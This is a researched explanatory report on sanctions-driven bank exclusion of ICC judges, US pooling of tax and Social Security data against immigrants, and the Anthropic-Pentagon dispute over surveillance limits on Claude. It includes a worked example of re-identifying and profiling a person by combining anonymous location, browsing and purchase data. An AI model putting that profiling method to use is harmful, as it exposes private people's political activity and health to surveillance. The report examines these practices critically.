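| Google, Amazon and Expedia accounts | American companies | Mostly required, though one licence covers some software for personal use |
| A credit card from a European bank | The bank, the card network or both | Required of an American network such as Visa or Mastercard, but not of the bank |
| A personal account at a European bank | The bank | Not required, unless payments passed through the United States |
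| Some contractors' work for the ICC in 2025 | Suppliers | Not required, except for services to people on the list |

The last row is the clearest case of over-compliance, in which a company turns away more people than the law requires. Two months after Trump's order, when the sanctions list included only Khan, the ICC was already having trouble with contractors, according to ULAG's *Two Months Since the US Sanctions Against the ICC*. Some non-governmental organisations had reportedly stopped working with it too. In January 2025, before the order, Human Rights Watch (2025) had urged the European Commission to prepare protection for European firms.

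### The prosecutor's email

In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his email and that his bank accounts had been frozen. According to DW, the AP attributed this to companies' fear of the US authorities. Weeks later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had not stopped serving the ICC. Microsoft, which had provided the email, said it had been in contact with the ICC throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection.

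Both accounts can be true, since Khan could lose his mailbox while his colleagues kept theirs. It is unclear from them whether Microsoft or the ICC's own staff disconnected him. Either way, US law did not allow Microsoft to provide services to Khan, so his disconnection looks more like compliance with the sanctions than over-compliance. Cutting off the whole ICC at that point would have gone beyond what the sanctions required.

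The ICC acted before it knew whether its other accounts were safe. It has had to move from American software to a European alternative, according to the CCBE (2026), which represents Europe's bar associations. IO+'s *How U.S. sanctions are luring Europe into a digital trap* identifies the alternative as openDesk and says such a switch is not yet practical for many organisations. A private person like Prost also cannot replace Visa and Mastercard by choosing different software.

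### The whole court on the list

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the ICC itself. Rubio said the aim was to cripple its operations if the two sides found no solution, and he threatened to dismantle it "brick by brick" (News' *US threatens to dismantle war crimes court with sweeping sanctions* (2026)). The ICC called this an assault on the rule of law.

The Treasury issued four licences that reduce the immediate effect. The broadest lets member states pay their contributions and lets the ICC pay salaries, rent and health insurance, but it expires on 7 April 2027. Another, with no end date, lets American companies keep supplying telecommunications, business software and cloud storage. A third covers the care of nine detainees, including the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, so the ICC can keep holding them. None of the licences covers the judges and prosecutors on the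 list.

ICC employees are not sanctioned merely for working there, but once the main licence runs out, an American bank could break the law by processing a payment they make on the ICC's behalf.

### Why banks drop customers

The US government can penalize a European bank even if the bank has no American customers. If the bank sends a dollar payment for a sanctioned person through an American bank, it may be liable for causing the American bank to break the law. The US government can also put the European bank on the sanctions list for giving such a person material support. Losing access to dollars would be far worse for a large bank than losing one judge's business.

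A bank can have a financial reason to close a judge's account even when a penalty for keeping it is very unlikely. Suppose the account earns the bank €200 a year, and its lawyers see a one in 10,000 chance that keeping it for another year will lead to a €10 million penalty. The expected cost is €1,000, so keeping the account for that year loses the bank €800 on average.

Now suppose that one in 20 wrongly excluded customers wins €20,000 in court. Closing the account then costs the bank €1,000 on average, more than the €800 it saves, so the bank keeps the judge's account open. Modest compensation can therefore change a bank's behaviour if enough customers can win it.

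The same imbalance affects requests for customers' data. Campaigners against politically motivated account closures report in The Freedom Frequency that criminals sent the digital bank Revolut a forged investigation order from a genuine Italian government email address. Over about five months in 2026, the criminals obtained the passport details and transaction histories of about 680 customers. The campaigners say the law gave the bank no grounds to refuse and did not require it to check who had sent the order. They add that refusing would have risked fines in the millions, while complying too readily carries no penalty.

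That is no longer quite true of closing or refusing accounts in the EU. In June 2026 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of a Slovenian bank that had refused a man a basic payment account because he was on the US sanctions list. He had not been convicted of the offence behind his listing, and neither the EU, the UN nor Slovenia had sanctioned him. The judges held that every consumer living legally in the EU has a right to a basic account. They said a bank may consider a foreign listing when it assesses money-laundering risk, but may not refuse an account on that basis alone (Court of Justice of the EU's *Banking services* (2026)).

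The ruling should help a judge like Hohler, because a basic account covers deposits, transfers and card payments. However, *An OFAC Listing Alone Does Not Justify Refusing a Bank Account* (Albrecht vom Kolke, Benson and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ruling protects only people acting in a personal capacity. The ICC, a human rights group or a supplier could not rely on the ruling. It also cannot oblige an American card network to process a payment.

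### The shield Europe has not used

The EU has a stronger tool, the Blocking Statute of 1996, which is meant to shield European companies and individuals from other countries' sanctions. It covers US measures against Cuba and Iran, and the Commission could extend it to the ICC sanctions. In *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026), a lawyer argues that the Commission should do so before the main US licence expires. The Coalition for the ICC, a network of more than 2,500 civil society groups, made the same demand in an open letter to the Commission's president (2026).

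The statute would not remove the US threat. Dutch banks such as ING, Rabobank and ABN AMRO have US operations subject to American law, so they would face conflicting orders (Atlantic Council). The statute could still influence their decisions by making it costly to drop the ICC, much like the compensation in the example above. It is doubtful that this cost would outweigh the fear of losing access to dollars for the largest banks, but more plausible for small ones with no American business.

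On 4 December 2026 the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, would not say whether the Commission would use the statute. He said it preferred diplomacy for now while preparing for other outcomes, and that it had published a notice telling European companies to keep serving the ICC (News' *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions* (2026)). Such a notice reassures companies but does not cover any fines they incur.

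### Three resolutions on financial repression

Three European assemblies addressed politically motivated exclusion from banking in 2026, according to the Freedom Frequency article. The European Parliament recognised that governments misuse international anti-money-laundering standards to get critics' accounts frozen or closed. It asked the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority to require checks before a freeze, offer redress to victims and guarantee access to basic banking. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe recognised financial repression as a distinct form of transnational repression, in which a state pursues its critics abroad.

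In July the parliamentary assembly of the OSCE, a security organisation whose members include the United States and Russia, adopted the most detailed proposals. Under them, states would presume that requests from known abusers, starting with Russia, are abusive unless shown otherwise. A government that had made abusive requests would have to correct the records and help restore basic banking before sending more.

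None of the three resolutions binds banks. In the article, campaigners want the United States to lead in implementing them because its rules set the standard for banks elsewhere, but Washington is itself sanctioning judges. The OSCE proposals would do little for those judges or for the Ottawa protesters, because they mainly target requests that authoritarian governments send abroad. The European Parliament's idea of guaranteed basic banking would help more people, because it would apply regardless of which government caused the exclusion.

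### Getting back in

A protester in Ottawa could recover an account by going home. The police did not share the details of drivers who left with banks, and the banks had to resume service once the RCMP changed its assessment. Iranians have had to sign a pledge or praise the government to get a phone line back, but Canada required neither. Still, leaving meant giving up the protest, and the appeal court later found that the regulations had criminalised some people who were not breaching the peace. People the police named by mistake had no official body to complain to, and the courts ruled too late to reopen any account.

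Unlike Canada's protesters, the ICC's judges can't end the sanctions against them by staying at home. By December 2026, the first four had been on the sanctions list for 18 months. In their lawsuit, the judges argue that there was no real emergency, that the US government froze their assets without due process and that the sanctions are meant to coerce future rulings. It is the fifth legal challenge to the sanctions order, and courts in earlier cases found that the order violated free speech (i24NEWS's *ICC judges sue Trump administration over sanctions in New York federal court*).

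Sanctions can also be lifted through political decisions. Joe Biden's administration lifted those that Trump had imposed in his first term on Khan's predecessor, Fatou Bensouda. In May 2026 Eunews (2026) reported that US sanctions on Francesca Albanese, a UN rapporteur, had been suspended. But a sanctioned judge may wait years for a change of president, and a new administration may object to rulings that the previous one liked.

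To get relief, the ICC as an institution would have to change what it does. Rubio demanded that it "end its threats" to Americans but did not set out exact terms. The State Department has said it may adjust the April deadline if member states make "meaningful progress" on US concerns, so the ICC's ability to keep paying its staff may depend on how much those governments concede.

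## Pooled government data and immigrants in the United States

European banks dropped the ICC's judges because they feared American sanctions. Inside the United States, the government can cut people off from similar services by changing an entry in its own records, because banks, employers and benefits offices all check them. In April 2025 officials did this to 6,231 living immigrants by recording them as dead. This was part of a wider effort to find immigrants and make them leave, using information people had supplied for tax, pensions, health care and visas.

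### What Palantir joined together

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, had drawn for years on driving licence records, Social Security files, court systems and data bought from commercial brokers. In April 2025 it hired Palantir, a data-analysis company, to build a system called ImmigrationOS. The contract was worth $29,898,236, according to OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS)*. ICE invited no competing bids and said only Palantir could do the work.

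ICE's justification for its ImmigrationOS contract with Palantir cited President Trump's executive order "Protecting the American People Against Invasion". According to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Palantir awarded $30 million to build ImmigrationOS surveillance platform for ICE* (2025), the system would help ICE find and arrest people it wanted to remove first, such as violent criminals and visa overstayers, track who was leaving voluntarily, and make deportations more efficient. In procurement filings quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), ICE also hoped to minimise "time and resource expenditure".

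Palantir built a second tool, ELITE, which shows officers a map of possible targets, a file on each person and a "confidence score" for the person's address. Latin Times' *ICE Agents Now Have Access to Data on 20 Million People* describes a system that combines 30 to 40 datasets and lets officers search them from their phones. ELITE reportedly gets some addresses from the federal health department, including Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes (Banner & Backbone Media's *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs* (2026)). Twenty states have sued over the use of immigrants' Medicaid data.

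ICE disclosed in October 2026 that it would also move its system for screening visa applicants to Palantir's software, according to Biometric Update's *ICE scraps visa vetting system recompete in favor of Palantir Foundry* (2026). An earlier Palantir-based system was already receiving copies of this visa data in 2014. ICE has not said whether the move will add any AI.

A database query is enough to join two files that share a Social Security number. AI is more useful when the files share no number, names are misspelled or a person has several old addresses, because it can estimate which records belong together. Jacobs reports in *The US just got an AI layer for immigration* that ImmigrationOS uses algorithms to match records, pick out unusual immigration histories and rank leads for officers. ICE also has a contract with Clearview AI and searches the company's tens of billions of internet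 images for priority suspects. Officers use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to compare faces they photograph in the street with pictures the government already holds.

Matthew Elliston, an ICE official, said at a trade fair in May 2026 that Palantir's technology had raised the agency's success rate in locating targets from about 27% to nearly 80%. He also said that investigative work that used to take hours now takes 10 to 15 minutes. Reports of his remarks do not explain how ICE measured success. Some of the gain probably comes from more up-to-date addresses, which would help officers even without AI.

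As in Xinjiang, cheaper identification seems to have come with more enforcement staff. ICE has been hiring, and in October 2026 it was rushing through a $100 million programme to place 142 intelligence analysts in more than two dozen cities, according to Paro (2026) in *This Week in Palantalk*.

### One employee, 1.28 million investigations

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has addresses that ICE lacks, because many immigrants file tax returns. Congress made tax information confidential in 1976, after President Nixon's White House had tried to harass people on its "enemies list". One exception lets another agency obtain some information for a criminal investigation unrelated to tax. The head of that agency, or its inspector general, must ask in writing, give the taxpayer's name and address, and explain why the information is relevant. The IRS may give the information only to staff "personally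 and directly engaged" in the investigation, who may use it for nothing else. Deportation is a civil process, so the exception does not cover it.

ICE asked for tax records three times in 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025).

| Date | What ICE asked for | What the IRS did |
|---|---|---|
| February | Addresses, Social Security numbers, relatives and internet data for about 700,000 people with deportation orders | Refused, because the request did not meet the legal requirements |
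| Mid-June | Information on its "full alien population" of more than 7 million | Refused on the same grounds |
| 27 June | The last known addresses of about 1.28 million people | Sent 47,289 addresses on 7 August |

The IRS and ICE had signed an agreement in April setting out how ICE should make requests, and the acting IRS commissioner, Melanie Krause, stepped down over it. The June requests still did not meet the agreement's requirements. An ICE official said the "primary goal" of the second request was "to enrich" ICE's data with recent addresses. When the third request arrived, the IRS official responsible for legal review told staff to send nothing until he approved it. Treasury officials then told the staff to ask a different official, who approved it the same day.

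ICE named one employee as personally and directly engaged in all 1.28 million investigations. Spending one minute on each would have taken that employee more than ten years of full-time work.

The IRS released an address when a name and identity number on ICE's list matched its own records and ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a ZIP code. It found 42,695 of the 47,289 people this way. In February 2026 the IRS admitted that some of the addresses ICE had supplied were incomplete, including some that read "Unknown Address". It put these at less than 5% of the total, or up to about 2,360 people. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly observed that ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" and still received a taxpayer's address (Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress tell court IRS unlawfully gave ICE bulk addresses* (2026)).

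The courts have accepted the agreement but not the way the IRS carried it out. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes both lines of cases. On 24 February 2026 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the tax code probably lets the IRS disclose addresses to ICE after a proper request. The judges found nothing in the text that requires a court order. The ruling supports the government's main legal argument. Attorney General Pamela Bondi welcomed it, saying that deporting illegal immigrants makes Americans safer (Washington Examiner (2026)).

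Kollar-Kotelly had blocked the bulk disclosures in November 2025, in a separate case about what the IRS had done. The D.C. Circuit upheld her order on 8 September 2026. The court found that the procedure probably broke the law because ICE did not have to supply an address for each taxpayer and because the information could reach people with no part in the investigation. The judges called the government's complaint that the order hindered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court", and warned officials that wilful disclosure can bring criminal penalties (FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (2026)).

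A judge in Massachusetts has also forbidden ICE to use the addresses it already holds. The government has appealed, arguing that the law authorises the disclosures and that the challengers have no right to sue (Shaw 2026, *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*). The appeals court in Boston scheduled a hearing for 7 October 2026. When the Congressional Research Service reported on the dispute in September, both court orders were still in force, so ICE could lawfully obtain addresses for genuine criminal investigations but not in bulk. Members of Congress had written letters, questioned the head of the IRS and supported the challengers in court, but Congress had not changed the law.

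### Recording the living as dead

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays pensions and disability benefits, and issues the numbers that Americans use to prove who they are to employers and banks. It keeps a master record for every number, including any date of death. Each night its computers copy new deaths into the Death Master File, which government agencies, banks and lenders use to prevent fraud.

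On 7 April 2025 Kristi Noem, then secretary of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, sent the SSA two memos. She asked the agency to "take all measures consistent with law" to stop convicted criminals and suspected terrorists who were in the country illegally from using Social Security numbers. DHS also sent a list of names. Jeremiah Schofield, a former senior SSA executive, gave the fullest account of what followed in a disclosure that Senators Blumenthal and Warren (2026) published with a letter to a former official.

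Schofield's office refused to enter death dates for people it had no reason to think were dead. Agency lawyers told him that entering them would be illegal, and his supervisor, Doris Diaz, agreed. While they looked for a lawful alternative, someone in the chief information officer's department entered the dates anyway, on the orders of its head, Scott Coulter. Coulter had joined the agency with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team.

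Analysts had wanted a few days to check the list. According to the disclosure, Coulter told them that the White House was calling him about it and that he would give the job to a DOGE employee. The analysts finished by the next morning. About 40 records had discrepancies, such as a name and birth date that did not match the Social Security number. The analysts sent these records back to DHS and do not know what happened to them. The agency recorded everyone on the list as having died on 8 March 2025, and the new entries appeared in the Death Master File the following day.

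Schofield says that banks freeze the accounts and cards of anyone listed as dead, that their benefits stop and that they can no longer legally work. People can also lose health care, housing and a driving licence. AP's *What we know about the Social Security Administration listing thousands of living immigrants as dead* (2025) notes that some banks open accounts for people without a Social Security number, so the effects probably varied. Nobody seems to have published how many people on the list lost accounts or jobs.

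The reported number ranges from about 6,100 to more than 6,300. The SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025), the agency's internal watchdog, puts it at 6,231.

### Two explanations for the list

The administration said the people on the list were on a terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records, but gave no evidence. The list included a 13-year-old and a person in their eighties. Staff checked some of the youngest people and found no sign of crimes. But the SSA later told its inspector general that it had listed these people because DHS said their parole had ended. Parole is temporary permission to enter and stay in the country, and it had allowed them to get Social Security numbers lawfully. The government cancelled their parole the same week it recorded them as dead.

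The White House said that taking away the immigrants' financial reason to stay would "encourage them to self-deport". Canada's account freeze and Russia's driving ban pressured people to do something that would end the penalty. These immigrants were pressured to leave, but they could end their penalty only by proving they were alive.

To get off the list, a person had to visit a Social Security office and prove their identity. People brought driving licences and work permits, and the agency had restored more than 30 people by 18 April, according to Newser's *Immigrants Deemed Dead Show Up at SSA Offices* (2025). That was about one in 200 of the people listed. The agency removed the death dates for everyone else in early June.

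On 23 June the Social Security Administration put a new marker on the records of the immigrants it had listed as dead. A bank that checks one of their numbers now receives the answer "unverified", which the system normally returns when a name or birth date does not match, according to a New York Times report quoted in Social Security News' *Widespread Resurrections Reported But They're Now Economic Zombies Instead* (2025). An unnamed official told the newspaper that this would achieve the same goal as listing them as dead (KFF Health News' *Social Security 'Resurrects' Immigrants From Death List; Benefits Still Blocked*). The new marker is closer to the truth than a death record, because it covers people who may have obtained a number properly but have no current immigration status. But a cautious bank may refuse an "unverified" customer much as it would refuse one listed as dead. The agency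 told staff to send anyone who asked about the marker to a DHS app, so people trying to regain access now have to go through the department that asked for their exclusion.

The inspector general confirmed these facts in August 2025 and said its auditors did not plan to look further. In June 2026 it published an audit of living people wrongly recorded as dead, but the sample ended in December 2024 and missed this case. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026) reports that the agency recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and found 12,504 of them to be wrong. It does not state whether that figure includes the immigrants, who would account for half of the errors if it does.

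### The second list

In late April 2025, Schofield says, DHS sent another list, with 2.7 million names, more than 400 times as many as the previous one. A colleague checked a random sample of 25. All were alive, most were citizens or permanent residents, and only two needed further investigation to establish whether they were in the country illegally. The sample was tiny, but if it was random, it is very unlikely that more than about a quarter of the people on the list were in the country illegally. That would leave about two million people whom the government had no immigration reason to exclude.

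Schofield refused to mark these people as dead and asked DHS for a clean list. In May he attended a meeting with Jon Koval, who had moved from the DOGE team at the SSA to DHS. Afterwards, according to Schofield's sworn statement, his superior phoned Koval on speakerphone and asked why DHS wanted them recorded as dead. Koval replied that their lives would be ruined and they would leave or, more likely, they would go to a government office for help and ICE would detain them.

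If that account is right, officials expected arrests when people tried to recover what they had lost. A Russian who goes to the enlistment office to recover his driving licence runs a similar risk. The SSA has since told staff to give ICE details of people's appointments, according to Alaska Native News' *Social Security Agency Tells Workers to Give ICE Details About Beneficiary Appointments*.

The evidence for the second list is weaker because it comes mainly from Schofield, whereas the inspector general confirmed the first. Schofield told The Washington Post (*Trump officials planned to mark 2.7 million living people as dead*) that no colleague would support him on the record, although one other person contributed anonymously to his disclosure. Koval did not respond to the newspaper. DHS did not answer its questions about the plan, but said that sharing information between agencies is essential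 to identify criminals and security threats. The SSA says it did not add 2.7 million names to the Death Master File, and Schofield says that, as far as he knew, it had not done so when he left in October 2025.

### Officials who refused

Staff at the IRS and the SSA refused unlawful requests, but their superiors found others who would comply. The staff were easy to replace, unlike an army unit that refuses to shoot. The IRS needed one other official to approve ICE's request, and the SSA needed a few people with access to a database. Officials who resisted also risked their careers. Diaz left abruptly within two weeks of agreeing with Schofield. Michelle King, an earlier acting head of the SSA, reportedly lost her post after refusing to let DOGE into its databases.

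These refusals still had some effect. The IRS turned down two requests, one for data on more than 7 million people, and Schofield's objections may be why the second death list went no further. The IRS officials' emails also gave Kollar-Kotelly evidence of how colleagues had bypassed the legal review.

Courts were slower and less consistent. In March 2025 a judge barred DOGE staff from SSA records that identified people. A week later Coulter became an SSA employee, which took him off the DOGE team. The death entries went ahead while the order was in force, and Schofield's lawyers argue that the entries violated it. The Supreme Court lifted the restriction in June 2025. The administration says it ended DOGE members' access at the start of 2026.

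### Citizens, taxpayers and voters

Data pooling also affects people whom immigration officers are not looking for. Kollar-Kotelly accepted that the Center for Taxpayer Rights, which gives free tax help to people on low incomes, had suffered a "significant decline" in the use of its services and had spent money on outreach to make up for it. Some of this was probably due to fear that filing a tax return would lead ICE to the filer's home, but the decline does not measure how many people stopped filing.

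Ten members of Congress warned in July 2025 that invalidating immigrants' Social Security numbers could stop their U.S. citizen children from receiving survivor benefits, according to *Sánchez, colleagues to Trump administration* (Office of Congresswoman Linda T. Sánchez, 2025).

Officials have also linked Social Security data to SAVE, a DHS system for checking immigration status, and states including Texas and Louisiana have used it to look for non-citizens on their voter rolls (EPIC, a privacy organisation). Social Security records are a poor source for this because they show a person's citizenship at their last contact with the agency, and most people have no duty to report a change. Someone who got a number as a foreign student and later became a citizen may still be listed as a foreigner. MALDEF (2025), a Latino civil rights group, quotes Leland Dudek, who ran the SSA when it made the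 death entries, as saying that its data is "not a reliable way to determine citizenship". As with Moscow's cameras, better matching would not correct a wrong record. On 9 October 2026 a court blocked the Justice Department from running state voter rolls through federal databases, and the department has asked permission to continue.

### AI policing and checks on the executive

Tokson (2025), a law professor, argues in *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* that AI policing pushes democracies towards authoritarian rule. Like Stead and Hobbs, he thinks automation would let rulers manage with fewer people and without anyone who might refuse orders. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, soldiers at the parliament did not fire on the unarmed people who blocked their way, but Tokson expects machines would have obeyed. Cheap, constant monitoring might also give police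 grounds to arrest almost anyone for some minor offence, which would let officials punish people selectively for political reasons.

The American cases best support the claim that automation leaves fewer people in a position to refuse orders, although AI had little to do with them. Once someone had entered a death date, software sent it to thousands of institutions without anyone else having to agree. Tokson also warns that full automation would remove potential whistleblowers. Schofield could speak out because the agency still needed his office to act, or at least preferred that it did. The claim that governments will need fewer officers has less support so far, since ICE has been recruiting.

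Tokson wants courts to use the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, to limit AI surveillance before it spreads. Police might be allowed to search camera footage only after a reported crime, perhaps only a serious one. Civilian boards could decide which crimes AI may be used to police. These rules would cover cameras and face searches better than pooled records. The judges who stopped the bulk tax disclosures relied on the 1976 privacy law and on rules about how agencies make decisions. Congress had written specific limits into that law decades before anyone could match a million names in an afternoon, and the judges could enforce them.

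*From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six AI systems, including Flock Safety's number-plate cameras in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and Xinjiang's police platform. It found features that serve authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, although its researchers had expected these features to differ between the two. They include the use of administrative records for policing and political punishment, gaps in regulation, human checks that staff do not carry out properly, and data that identifies vulnerable groups. Because the researchers chose only systems used for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information, the comparison can't show how often the same features exist without leading to abuse.

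Three of the four features fit what happened here. Officials used tax and pension records for another purpose. ICE reduced the requirement for a "personally and directly engaged" investigator to a formality by naming one person for every case. Officials also used the death list to single out people by immigration status. The fourth feature, gaps in regulation, explains less because a detailed law already protected tax records and officials circumvented it.

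The study also finds that fragmented systems can be as harmful as centralised ones, because each participant can blame another. The SSA did rely on DHS's word about who was on the list. But fragmentation also gave immigrants some protection, because ICE had to ask the IRS for addresses and the IRS's lawyers could refuse. A single database that ICE could search directly would have removed that protection.

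*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, proposes three technical defences. The first is stronger privacy protection, including differential privacy, which adds random noise to data or to a model's training so that the results reveal very little about any one person. The second is AI that can explain its decisions in a form that courts can check. The third is tools for the public, such as phone software that disguises faces. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that privacy protection makes models less accurate, that officials could publish only the explanations that suit them and that governments could adapt to face-disguising tools. Fazl Barez also co-wrote the comparison of six systems, so the two papers are not fully independent.

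Most of these proposals would not have helped the people in the tax and death cases. Differential privacy protects individuals when an agency publishes statistics, but ICE wanted the exact addresses of named people. Methods for explaining opaque models would not have helped, because the IRS matched names and numbers and an official typed in a false date. Tools that disguise faces would not have protected tax records. The proposals are better suited to Clearview's searches and ELITE's address scores, especially if people could demand to know why the software had linked them to an address.

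Tamper-proof audit logs, another of their ideas, would have been more useful, because they could have shown the IRS's faulty disclosures to an outside inspector in August 2025, six months before the agency admitted them. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argues that its software already protects privacy through detailed access permissions and logs. But those controls depend on the agency that sets them. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that ICE let new staff use ELITE before they had passed background checks, and that the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires. Companies can also try to limit how officials use their products, as Anthropic did in its contract dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance.

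## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. President Trump responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An AI supplier can be harder to get around than the IRS lawyers who held up ICE's request for addresses, because only a few companies make the most capable models.

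### "All lawful uses"

The fullest public record of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Claude's terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

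In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

The Pentagon argues that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. It also worries that it could not run an air defence system under Anthropic's terms. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Thayer (2026), speaking for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*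 that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and said his company had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone. On surveillance, he told Michael that existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible.

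### Three legal purchases

The gap Amodei described is easiest to see with data that companies sell. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. The Court did not decide whether an agency needs one to buy similar records from a data broker.

Suppose an agency lawfully buys three files, none of which contains names. One lists where phones have been, another the websites that people visited, and the third their card purchases. In a city of a million adults, one phone spends its nights in a block of flats with 200 adult residents and its working days at a hospital with 500 staff. If people's homes had nothing to do with their jobs, the number of adults who would match both places by chance is

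200 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.1

So the phone almost certainly belongs to the one resident who works at the hospital, and a staff list gives her name. A bank card used in three shops while her phone was in each of them is probably hers. The browsing history from her home internet connection is probably hers too, unless she shares the flat.

A model can then read the three files together and draw inferences about her. She has looked up the law on strikes, spent four Thursday evenings at a union hall and paid for 300 printed leaflets, so she is probably organising a strike. She has also bought folic acid and visited a clinic twice, so she may be pregnant. None of the sellers knew either of these things, and no officer needed a judge's permission to find them out.

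An ordinary database could join some of the data, and AI helps with the rest, as it does with ICE's records. Identifying a Hacker News user cost Lermen and colleagues $1 to $4. If a profile like this one cost the same, a million would cost $1 million to $4 million. Analysts spending one working day on each would need about 4,000 years of labour. Some profiles would be wrong, because people lend their phones and buy things for their relatives.

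Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. For example, an officer who asked about one suspect could receive profiles of everyone who regularly meets him.

The example supports Amodei's claim that individually legal steps can add up to something the law would restrict if police did it directly. It doesn't show that a company should be the one to fill this gap in the law. A ban on "mass" surveillance is also vague. Compiling profiles of a million people would clearly violate it and compiling one would not, but 500 is unclear, so the ban's effect depends heavily on who interprets it.

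### The ultimatum and the label

On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on the 27th. Otherwise the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next afternoon Trump announced his order on social media, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced the label.

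A supply-chain risk label lets the department exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. The government normally reserves the label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The department applied it to Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company had to bring two cases (Anthropic, 2026). The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The two designations and the two announcements differed greatly in reach.

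| Measure | Whom it bound | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Every federal agency | Blocked by the California court |
| Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic | Every company that does business with the military, in all its dealings | Struck down; the government conceded that it had no legal basis |
| Label under the 2010 law | Suppliers to the department's national security systems | Struck down |
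| Label under the 2018 law | The department, and contractors in their work for it | In force |

The surviving label is much narrower than Hegseth's announcement. The department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and contractors may not use them in work for the department. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the label does not cover the rest of the federal government. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers had told the California court that the label under the 2010 law left contractors free to use Claude for other customers.

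Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Some of the damage came from customers that were not bound by any order. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of dealing with it, and law firms suggested that defence contractors reconsider their relationship with the company. European banks had similarly weighed the risk of dealing with the ICC's judges.

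Despite its losses, the company raised $81.3 billion on 19 November in what Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* calls the largest share offering ever. By then a judge had been blocking the broadest measures for almost eight months, so the offering is weak evidence of how those measures would have affected the company.

### Two courts

Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that a supplier does not become an "adversary" under the 2010 law by insisting on contract terms. The department's only justification was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. The evidence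 showed that Anthropic could not reach or alter a model once the department had installed it, and the government stopped relying on that claim. The day after Hegseth signed the label, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other label by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks "manipulates" the product, whatever Anthropic's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". In his view, the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

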